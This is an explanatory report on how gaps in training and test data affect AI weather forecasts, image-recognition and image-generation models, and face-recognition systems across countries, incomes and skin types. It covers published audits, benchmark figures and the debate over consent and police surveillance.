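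The physics behind this is fairly well understood. The Earth's rotation organises mid-latitude weather into systems thousands of kilometres wide, which models can follow for a week or more. Thunderstorms, which are tens of kilometres wide and develop within hours, dominate tropical weather. Slow changes in the oceans make broad wet and dry periods in the tropics easier to predict at long range. SAFE's reversal came by 48 hours, well before the crossover in rainfall, so the greater spread of mid-latitude weather more likely caused the early part of the reversal.

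These weather differences also limit how much missing stations can explain the income gap. Keane and colleagues cite earlier work that found forecasts for the northern mid-latitudes were significantly worse in summer than in winter. The region's wealth and its stations hardly change between seasons, but summer has more thunderstorms.

### What a model-made reference can hide

SAFE's scores could also make forecasts for poor countries look too good. Let F be the true error of a forecast, A the error of the reference, and c the correlation between the two, with F and A both as root mean squares. If neither has a constant bias, the error that a researcher measures is

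measured error = √(F² + A² − 2cFA)

In a region with few observations, the forecast error F might be 2°C and the reference error A 1.5°C, with a correlation c of 0.8 between them because the AI model has learned many of the reference's mistakes. The measured error is then 1.2°C. In a region with many observations, F might be 1.5°C, A 0.3°C and c 0.2, which gives a measured error of about 1.5°C. The forecasts are worse in the first region but score better. A constant bias that the forecast shares with the reference disappears from the score completely. If the errors were independent, mistakes in the reference would make forecasts look worse than they are.

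The timing of SAFE's reversal suggests that shared errors of this kind did not cause it. An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 begins with ERA5's errors, but its errors should become less like ERA5's as the forecast runs on. The scores should therefore understate errors in poorly observed countries most at 12 hours, yet that is when most of the models did worst there. The real gap at short range may well be larger than the few hundredths of a degree that SAFE reports, but only independent measurements could show how much larger.

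The same reasoning applies to the comparison between AIFS and IFS. AIFS trained on ERA5, so scoring against ERA5 should help it most where ERA5 contains the most errors from the model used to produce it. Olivetti and Messori nevertheless found that AIFS did best in rich areas. ECMWF's follow-up used the operational analysis, which starts from short IFS forecasts and may favour IFS where there are few observations. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that dense observations in low-lying areas could explain why AIFS did better on flat land, and they planned to test this with a map of observation density.

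Checking models against several references helps somewhat. Puthiyaveettil and colleagues scored AIFS and three physics models against ERA5, the Japanese reanalysis JRA-3Q, and weather stations. The models ranked much the same against each reference, though less consistently for rainfall and humidity. This is good evidence of which model is best overall, but weaker evidence of how large the errors are in places without instruments, because both reanalyses have few local observations there and the stations are elsewhere.

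Station data avoid the forecast model's errors but still have gaps in coverage. Kocsis and Baran compared the physics model and the AI model after statistically correcting both. One day ahead, the physics model was significantly better at about 18% of stations and the AI model at about 7%. In the tropics, the AI model was better at 12% of stations and the physics model at 9%, but the tropics have so few stations that they hardly affect the total. If each latitude band were weighted by its area, the physics model's lead would shrink to about 14% against 9%. The test set that turned a 9% error rate into 6% had the same fault. The comparison also shows that a map with no visible pattern can hide a regional difference, although the two models did not differ significantly at most stations.

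The result also depends on which variable is tested. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the AI model beat the physics model for rain in all three main regions of the world, again when scored against stations. The rain and wind results favour different models, so neither justifies a general claim about which kind of forecast serves the tropics better. ECMWF upgraded both of its ensemble systems in May 2026, so the wind results describe versions no longer in use.

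### Stations, observations and weighted training

Linsenmeier and Shrader argue that better monitoring in poor countries would narrow the gap in accuracy. The best experiment on this had mixed results. During AMMA, a field campaign in West Africa, scientists took many more observations than usual, and researchers later ran ECMWF's forecasts with and without them. The extra data corrected the starting conditions, but Keane and colleagues report that the benefit to the forecasts disappeared after 24 hours. This was partly because the model represented the land surface and airborne particles poorly. The experiment used an older physics model and covered a limited period, so it can't show what decades of denser observations would do for a reanalysis and the AI models trained on it.

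New stations would also help forecasters learn how their forecasts usually go wrong. Kocsis and Baran used the previous 60 days of forecasts and measurements to correct each new wind forecast. Both ECMWF systems did worse than a forecast made from the station's 50 most recent wind readings until they were corrected, after which they did significantly better for up to 11 days ahead. This kind of local correction needs recent local measurements, so it can't be done for places without a station.

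Some tropical weather services may gain more from forecasting what is predictable in their region. East Africa's rains from October to December depend strongly on El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific, so statistical models can use ocean conditions to forecast them several months ahead. Farmers can use such a forecast to help choose a crop, though not to work out which afternoon a storm will come.

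Developers could also train AI models directly on observations instead of reanalysis. The models would not inherit ERA5's false rainfall or its outdated map of the Amazon. Mozaffari and colleagues expect developers to depend on reanalysis until models trained only on observations perform as well. Even then, developers would have no training data for places without observations, so accuracy there would depend heavily on how well satellites could replace instruments on the ground.

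A cheaper option is to change the loss function, the average penalty that a model is trained to reduce. Olivetti and Messori propose giving more weight to grid points where forecasts are poor, or adding a penalty for uneven performance. *Enforcing Equity in Neural Climate Emulators* (2024) points out that researchers rarely consider fairness when they assess AI climate models.

Training a model on ERA5 does not necessarily favour regions with dense data. Mozaffari and colleagues say that training favours such regions, but they do not measure this. On a complete grid with area weights, a square kilometre of Chad counts as much as one of France, however many stations each has. Places still get unequal weight because their errors differ in size. In the invented example above, once forecasts have lost their skill, the mid-latitude place contributes 25 times as much squared error as the tropical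 one. Dividing each error by the local spread would remove that imbalance.

Weights can't correct errors in the reference data, however. Suppose ERA5 is two degrees too warm in a highland area without stations. If developers give the area more weight, the model will reproduce that error more closely, and its score against ERA5 will improve.

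## Photographs from the web and the countries they miss

People who collect photographs from the web often don't know which country a picture comes from, so they can't easily tell which countries are missing. Much object-recognition software was trained on such collections.

### How ImageNet and Open Images became default training data

Jia Deng and colleagues released the first version of ImageNet in 2009. By 2011 it had 14 million images. Many developers trained their models on a smaller version from 2012, which had about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Open Images followed in 2016 with links to about 9 million photographs under licences that allow reuse. People checked the labels in both collections.

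DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, explain that the makers of most such collections started from a list of English words and searched sites such as Flickr, a photo-sharing service, for pictures with those tags. The sampling frame was therefore the online photographs that an English search could find. A garment or festival with no English name had no category. Even when English has a word for something, searching for its translation can bring up different pictures, as the researchers found when they searched Flickr for weddings and spices in English and Hindi.

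Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, stress that both collections were academic benchmarks and that the problems arose when they were later reused. Labelling millions of photographs is expensive, but the collections were free, and developers could download models already trained on them. Developers in poor countries had the most reason to rely on them because they had the least money for new data. *Flickr Africa* (Naggita, LaChance and Xiang, 2023) reports that Google Scholar listed more than 42,000 citations of ImageNet by September 2022.

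Shankar and colleagues worked out where the pictures came from using accompanying text and information about each web address. About 45% of the ImageNet images they could locate came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. India had about 18% of the world's people, so its representation ratio was about 0.12, while the ratio for the United States was about 10. In Open Images, 32% of the located images were American, 1% were Chinese and 2% were Indian.

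The researchers could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photographs, and a smaller share of ImageNet. If American pictures are easier to locate, the measured imbalance is larger than the real one, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. For India's share of Open Images to match its share of the world's population, about 23% of the unlocated photographs would have to be Indian, compared with 2% of the located ones.

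Shankar and colleagues then asked crowd workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched certain labels and came from a community they identified with. A model trained on ImageNet was likely to label their pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail armour. It labelled others as cloth, academic gowns or vestments. In every case the researchers examined, the face had influenced the model most, rather than the wedding clothes.

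A second test used pictures from 15 countries. A model trained on Open Images recognised American bridegrooms with consistently high confidence, but its confidence varied widely for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan. Results for some other categories were similar across countries.

The workers found test pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, and the researchers used a classifier to pick out relevant pictures for the second test. Photographs that classifiers can't recognise were therefore less likely to enter either test, so the real gap may be larger. The study compares the models' confidence on only a few categories of people, which is not enough to estimate an overall error rate.

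### Household items and income

A team of photographers created the Dollar Street collection by taking pictures of household items in 264 homes across 54 countries, rather than relying on web search. The collection also records each family's monthly consumption, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues used 20,455 of these photographs to test five commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and a sixth system trained on public data. They counted a result as correct if any of a system's top five predictions matched the label.

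Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The country figures are less certain than the income figures, because the collection averages only five homes per country. All six systems labeled soap in a Nepalese home as food.

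Rich and poor homes are mostly in different countries, so the income gap could reflect differences between countries. But accuracy also rose with income among the 2,221 photographs from India alone. Adding more photographs from India would therefore not be enough if they mostly showed its richer homes.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Dollar Street sometimes labels an object by its use, so the pots a poor family uses to keep things cool count as "refrigerators", and a system that answers "pot" is marked wrong. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds a second label with the object's usual name. Labelling objects only by use causes measurement bias, which photographs of more homes would not remove. Also, the people who judged the systems' answers all lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues think this had very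 little effect.

### Who takes the pictures of a country

Naggita and colleagues searched Flickr for the names of all 54 African countries and four European countries with populations similar to four of the African ones. Switzerland and Sierra Leone each have 8 to 9 million people, but the search found 129,518 pictures with location data for Switzerland, about 18 times as many as the 7,303 for Sierra Leone.

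Foreigners took most of the African pictures. In samples of 2,000 pictures per country, they took 2.7 times as many as locals in Sierra Leone, 3.7 times as many in the Central African Republic and 4.4 times as many in Djibouti. Locals took more in the samples from Switzerland, Finland and Cyprus. The contrast is less sharp in the full collections, where foreigners took 4.3 times as many pictures as locals in Sierra Leone and 1.4 times as many in Switzerland. These figures use the home locations in photographers' profiles, so an emigrant visiting family counts as a foreigner.

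A country's representation ratio does not measure this problem. Sierra Leone could have its full share of a dataset and still be shown mainly through visitors' photographs. But visitors don't seem to be the reason pictures of homes are scarce, since about 90% of the sampled pictures showed public places in both the African and the European countries. If that holds for the full collections, Flickr has nearly 13,000 geotagged pictures of private places in Switzerland and only about 700 in Sierra Leone.

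Licensing further reduces the number of pictures developers can use. About 80% of the pictures in the country searches had an "All Rights Reserved" licence. Searching by name also fails for some countries. Of the results for "Chad" that had a location, only 5% came from Chad, while 55% came from the United States.

### Has scale closed the gap?

Newer vision-language models such as CLIP train on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, using images paired with captions from the web. They can then pick which of several written labels best fits a new picture. They are much more accurate on ImageNet than early models, but this doesn't establish that they work equally well on pictures from Nigeria and Norway.

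Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by paid contributors in six world regions. For each percentage point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 0.5 points on Dollar Street and about 1.4 points on three other common tests, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses.

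The gap in accuracy between European and African photographs on Dollar Street more than tripled between the weakest models and the best. That comparison exaggerates the change, because a model that recognises almost nothing can't have a large gap. ResNets, an older family of models, already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and ImageNet scores did not predict their size. These results are evidence that progress failed to close the gap, and weaker evidence that it made the gap much wider.

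In a later test of a much larger increase in data, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web (*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, 2025). Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those with smaller datasets went through them repeatedly. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE.

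| Test and model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Dollar Street, medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street, large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE, medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE, large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scale reduces disparities. The GeoDE figures support this, but on Dollar Street the income gap stayed at about 30 points even with a hundred times as much data. More data did improve the medium model's accuracy at identifying which country a Dollar Street photograph came from, given ten examples per country, from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion.

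The smaller datasets were random samples of the largest one, so each country's share stayed about the same while its number of pictures grew. If having too few pictures were the only problem, a hundredfold increase should have narrowed the income gap. The labels may explain part of the remaining gap, since a model can recognise a straw mat and still not label it a bed.

### Filtering by language and quality

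Developers usually discard much of what they collect, and many keep only image-caption pairs with English captions. This removes a large share of the pictures from countries where people write in other languages. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by training otherwise identical models on English pairs alone and on pairs in all languages. They machine-translated the captions in the all-language set into English to separate the effect of the pictures from that of the languages. Each model processed 10 billion pairs.

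| Test | English only | All languages, translated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% | +5.6 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% | +1.4 |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% | +1.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% | −2.1 |
| COCO, matching pictures to captions | 59.3% | 54.0% | −5.3 |

The English-only model tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, it was right for 29.9% of pictures from homes in the lowest income group and 62.4% of those in the highest. Training on all languages narrowed the gap from 32.5 points to 27.4.

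ImageNet and COCO, another standard collection, both contain mostly Western pictures, so developers who chose a model by its scores on them would pick the English-only one. As with the weather models, the test data have the same gaps as the training data. Even on Crossmodal-3600, a more international test set with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions, Pouget and colleagues found no significant difference between the models when the captions were in English. Most of the Crossmodal-3600 pictures from non-Western countries look like tourists' photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars.

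Researchers can reduce the trade-off between performance on Western and global tests. In *No Filter*, a model trained on all languages for five-sixths of the time and then on English for the rest matched the English-only model on ImageNet and was still two points better on landmarks. Training first on English and then on all languages gave a worse compromise. Meta reports that Meta CLIP 2, trained on pairs from around the world, beats its English-only counterpart on ImageNet by 0.8%. Meta's model was much larger than those in *No Filter*, so small models may lack the capacity to learn both kinds of material well.

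Quality filters can exclude countries without mentioning language. A common method uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture and discards the low scorers. Wang and colleagues kept 5 billion English pairs this way and compared them with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The filter improved results on Western tests and worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. A likely reason is that a model with little experience of Nigerian kitchens gives their captions low scores, so the filter removes the very pictures that later models need. (Developers filter text for language models in similar ways.)

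### Current image collections

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify countries from English captions in three large image-text collections: Re-LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions. They looked at captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens. Among those that gave a location, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its representation ratio is about 0.2.

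Between 55% and 58% of the English captions named no place, and for living rooms in Re-LAION the figure was 85%. People may be more likely to mention the country when they photograph somewhere far from home. If so, many of the unlabelled pictures come from the countries that already dominate, and the true imbalance is larger. The method seems reliable for captions that name a place. On hand-checked web captions, 91% of the countries it identified were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have.

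How often a country appeared correlated strongly with its total economic output (0.82). It also depended on caption language, with South America's share rising to 26.4% in Spanish captions. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) ran a similar check on French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions from another collection, WIT. The countries shown varied by language, but the richest economies still took a large share. Adding languages therefore helps countries where those languages are spoken, but doesn't remove the advantage of wealthy countries.

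More pictures of a country don't always mean more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION, but its pictures are less varied because so many show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Across countries, the number of pictures correlated moderately with their visual variety (0.54).

### Current models and image generators

*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tests vision-language models on cultural knowledge from different countries. On questions with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 95% for China and 67% for Algeria. PaliGemma2-10B, from Google, scored 64% for the United States and 62% for China. The paper finds that models tend to do better on regions with more publicly available training data. The Qwen result suggests that a developer's choice of data can also determine which countries benefit. These are small models, and larger ones may have narrower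 gaps.

Image generators have a further problem, because they must choose what to show when a prompt leaves it open. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, examined 160,000 pictures of ten everyday subjects in 16 countries from four generators: three versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1. They asked a vision-language model questions about each picture, such as what kind of road it showed, and calculated a diversity score for each question:

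score = (e^H − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of possible answers and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the answers. The score is 0 if every picture gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. With two possible answers and an 85/15 split, the score is about 0.53.

The generators showed India, Nigeria and Colombia as the poorest countries, with an average rating of 2.3 on a five-point scale of affluence, compared with 3.5 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Incomes differ between these countries, so the gap isn't necessarily an error. The lack of variety is better evidence of a fault. In the generated pictures of cars in Nigeria, 77% had a dirt or gravel road in the background. The generated objects had an average diversity score of 0.44, compared with 0.60 for the real photographs in GeoDE. The oldest generator,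 Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 0.51, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.40.

Missing training pictures can't fully explain this narrowness. Pictures for richer countries scored slightly lower on overall diversity, and those for the United States and the United Kingdom were among the least varied. In the caption study by Basu and colleagues, real pictures from the collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.3 were 2.7 times as diverse as the ones it generated, so the model did not reproduce all the variety in its training data. Short prompts may account for part of the difference, because they often produce a close-up of the object.

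Video generators seem to be an exception. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) found that they performed fairly evenly on tourist attractions across regions, and that an attraction's fame made little difference. But most scores were only 3 to 4 out of 5, and the paper suggests that the models may be about equally mediocre everywhere. If so, gaps between regions could grow as the models improve, much as on Dollar Street, where the strongest models had larger gaps than the weakest.

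### Photographs collected for the purpose

Developers can pay for photographs instead of scraping them. GeoDE, which was built this way, contains 61,940 pictures of 40 kinds of object, deliberately balanced between regions. *GeoDE* (2023) reports that its makers own the rights, paid the photographers and excluded personally identifiable information. Collecting pictures by hand is expensive, as Naggita and colleagues point out, and the resulting collections are tiny by current standards. The largest dataset that Wang and colleagues used has 1.6 million image-text pairs for every photograph in GeoDE.

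A small collection can still be useful late in training. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns visual features into labels, on Dollar Street photographs. They then tested it on other Dollar Street photographs and on GeoDE.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Dollar Street | 23.5% | 76.8% |
| Regional gap on Dollar Street | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
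| Accuracy on GeoDE | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| Regional gap on GeoDE | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Much of the improvement on Dollar Street probably comes from learning how that collection labels things, including the way it names objects by their use. The GeoDE result is more convincing because the retraining used no GeoDE photographs. It also suggests that the model's visual features already contained much of the necessary information, and that the last layer had learned to connect them mainly with Western examples. IEEE Spectrum reports that MLCommons, which runs machine-learning benchmarks, has released Dollar Street as training data for this kind of use.

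Careful selection from existing pictures can help too. DINOv2, a mid-sized model trained on automatically curated data, had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE of the 98 models, at 2.5 points, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large. GeoDE may be the easier test partly because its contributors sent in their photographs online. They probably had a phone and an internet connection, so the collection may contain few of the very poor homes that Dollar Street's photographers visited.

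## Face datasets: audits, repairs and the objection to being included

Face datasets can leave out much of the world's population, as collections of household photographs do. The gap is harder to fill in face datasets because every added picture is personal data, and police may use the resulting software to look for the person pictured or for people like them.

### Gender Shades

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that labelled faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products in *Gender Shades*, after checking whether existing test collections were good enough to use. They sorted faces by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and counted the three darkest types as "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each can include many skin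 tones.

The two face datasets examined in "Gender Shades" included few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government dataset of 500 public figures, had about 22, although its makers had tried to make it geographically diverse.

| Group | IJB-A | Adience | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% |
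| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% |

The new benchmark contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament and populations near one end or the other of the skin-type scale. The portraits were already public. Most showed a neutral or smiling face in good light, so they should have been easy to classify.

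| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The figures are the share of each group that the software mislabelled. The paper calls them one minus the positive predictive value, but the totals only add up if they are shares of each group. A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought Microsoft's product was right for about 94% of people. The mix of people in IJB-A, an older test set, would have lowered the overall error to 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM, with the same error rates in each group.

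None of the companies disclosed its training data, so the audit could not trace the gap to representation bias. It did weaken another explanation, that the African portraits were of lower quality. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, yet Microsoft's software mislabelled 23.8% of the about 154 darker-skinned women in them and none of the about 192 darker-skinned men. It also made no mistakes on lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them.

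Part of the gap in error rates between women and men may come from where each company sets the cut-off score between "female" and "male", rather than from its data. Face++ mislabelled 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men, which is consistent with a cut-off that favoured "male". If so, moving the cut-off would have reduced errors on women without any new photographs, but increased errors on men.

### The re-audit and the companies' repairs

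*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions of their systems by then.

| Company | Error for darker women, May 2017 | Error for darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
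| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they released their updates, which suggests that public criticism made the named companies act. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The first paper also gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the benchmark and tune its software to those portraits.

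IBM reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5%, on its own copy of the benchmark. It counted only predictions its software made with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every prediction.

Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started collecting more pictures with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. It made these changes together and did not publish the effect of each. More varied data probably helped, but the public evidence can't show how much. IBM and Face++ did not publish the make-up of their old and new training sets either.

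Researchers can run a cleaner test with FairFace, a public collection of about 108,000 faces balanced across seven racial groups. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) retrained a small gender classifier in several ways without changing its design. They tested it on 2,504 faces, mostly East Asian, from the All-Age-Faces collection.

| Further training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
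|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 48.6% |
| FairFace, with correct labels | 95.4% | 79.7% |
| FairFace, then a mix that included All-Age-Faces | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| FairFace, labelled by the classifier itself | 97.4% | 54.1% |
| The same, with equal numbers labelled male and female | 82.4% | 77.3% |

Here the new data clearly caused the improvement. The classifier had mislabelled half the women in this test, even though its original training set was split almost evenly between men and women. Training on FairFace closed about two-thirds of the gap. Training on pictures from the same collection as the test closed the rest, though the classifier may partly have learned that collection's photographic style.

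The last two rows describe a repair for developers who have varied pictures but no labels. When the classifier was trained on its own labels for the FairFace pictures, it mostly relearned its mistakes. Forcing it to use equal numbers of "male" and "female" labels narrowed the gap to five points, but accuracy for men fell by almost 16 points.

### Matching faces is a different task

A gender classifier puts a single face into a category, whereas face recognition estimates whether two pictures show the same person. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between pictures of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person.

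Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which it had not tested. Their own study, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), did test face recognition, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs from visa, immigration, border and police files.

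False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were two to five times as common for women as for men. In American police photographs, American Indians had the highest false positive rate.

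In the American police photographs, Black people had a high false positive rate but the lowest false negative rate. An algorithm that gives unusually high similarity scores to any two Black faces would produce both results, because almost all systems use the same threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues mention that the low false negative rate may also reflect differences between groups in the time between photographs. At border crossings, where the pictures were worse, false negatives were more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

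The best evidence that training data matter comes from comparing developers. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces. Every algorithm processed the same photographs, so East Asian faces can't be inherently harder to tell apart. The developers' training data are the most likely explanation, but NIST did not see those data or analyse causes. In NIST's announcement of the study, Grother called the results "an encouraging sign" for more diverse training data. NIST's current page on the subject, *FRTE Demographics*, lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of a gap in false positives.

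Large gaps are not inevitable either. In 2019, some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

### Why the searched database matters

A search compares one face with every face in a database, so small error rates add up. If m is the chance of a false match with one similar person and the database holds n such people, then, treating the comparisons as independent,

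chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at one in a million and 50,000 similar people, that is about 5%.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives recent examples from searches of a database of about 350,000 people. They include false positive rates about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for Eastern European women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The gap therefore still depends heavily on the algorithm.

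Some of these differences come from the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between people in the same group, dividing by these numbers gives East Asian women about 60 times the Eastern European rate per person in the database, and West African women about 50 times. The unadjusted figures of 200 and 19 therefore probably greatly overstate how differently the algorithms treated East Asian and West African women.

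### The British police search system

In December 2025, the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that British police use to search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database. At a lower threshold setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Breaking the results down by race alone hides a large difference between Black men, at 0.4%, and Black women, at 9.9%.

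The Guardian reported that police leaders had known about the bias since 2024. They raised the threshold, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. A higher threshold reduces false matches without new training data, but it misses more of the people police are looking for. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would begin testing it in early 2026.

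Error rates like these can justify changing or withdrawing a system even if nobody knows their cause. They don't show that the old algorithm was trained on too few pictures of Black women, and adding more might not have closed the gap.

### Collecting faces with and without consent

In 2019 IBM tried to supply more varied data itself by releasing Diversity in Faces, which contained detailed measurements of about a million faces in Flickr photographs. The photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences, which allow others to reuse a picture, but such a licence does not mean that the person in the picture agreed to have their face measured. NBC News reported that people in the collection did not know they were in it, and residents of Illinois sued IBM under a state law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. The same objection applies to FairFace, which also took most of its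 pictures from Flickr.

Sony AI's FHIBE benchmark, which *Nature* published in November 2025, is a consent-based image collection. Sony paid participants, asked them to describe their own ancestry and pronouns, and let them withdraw their pictures later. The benchmark contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, about a hundredth as many images as Diversity in Faces. That is enough to test many systems but far too few to train a large model.

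The detailed descriptions can also help researchers find causes. Some models were less accurate for people who used "she/her" pronouns, and Sony's researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They could not have found this link by counting the women and men in the training data.

### Faces in LAION-5B

Developers have trained image generators on far larger collections of pictures, gathered without asking the people in them. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million web addresses from the 2024 version of one such collection. Fewer than half still led to a usable picture, and those pictures contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse.

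The researchers used two programs to estimate each person's age, sex and race. In both sets of estimates, most people were between 20 and 39, men outnumbered women, and 50% to 60% were white. Women were over-represented among younger people and men among older people. The multilingual part of the collection was slightly more racially diverse than the English part, but had an even larger male majority.

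The stated margin of error, about half a percentage point, is far too small because it ignores mistakes by the two programs that labelled the faces by sex. The first program, which was trained on FairFace, put the male share at 57% to 61%, and the second put it at over 70%. The first identifies sex correctly for 94% of faces in its own benchmark. At that error rate, an evenly split collection would come out as 56% male even if every mistake were a woman labelled as a man. Both estimates are higher than that, so the male majority is probably real.

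The estimate for race is less certain. The same program correctly identifies 93.7% of white faces and 75.4% of others. If it labels 55% of a collection as white, the true share could be from 44% to 59%, depending on how often it labels other people as white. The programs may also be less accurate on ordinary web pictures than on their benchmarks.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared the racial groups with an equal split rather than with their shares of the world's population. They also warn that an imbalance in the data does not translate directly into bias in a model.

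### The objection to better coverage

Some people in under-represented groups don't want developers to add more of their faces to datasets. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in a 2017 essay, *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, that Black people have no reason to help improve a technology that police will use against them. Software that recognises members of a group more reliably also makes it easier to follow them to a protest or a place of worship. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and subjected to face recognition searches.

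The usual reply is that inaccurate software already harms these groups. Staying out of the training data doesn't keep anyone out of a police database. Suppose a database has 10,000 photographs of group A and 30,000 of group B, and the chance of a false match with each photograph is one in ten million for A and one in a million for B. An innocent person from A has a 0.1% chance of a false match in a search, while one from B has a 3% chance. B's risk is higher because the software had too few of its faces to train on, which made false matches more likely, and because the database holds more of its photographs.

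False matches also have consequences outside policing. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches in its shops. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

The reply is a stronger argument against using inaccurate software than for collecting more faces. Police could also prevent false matches by raising the match threshold, removing innocent people's photographs from the database, or not running the searches at all. These options reduce surveillance, which better training data may increase. Greater accuracy also doesn't help people whom police identify correctly but had no good reason to look for.

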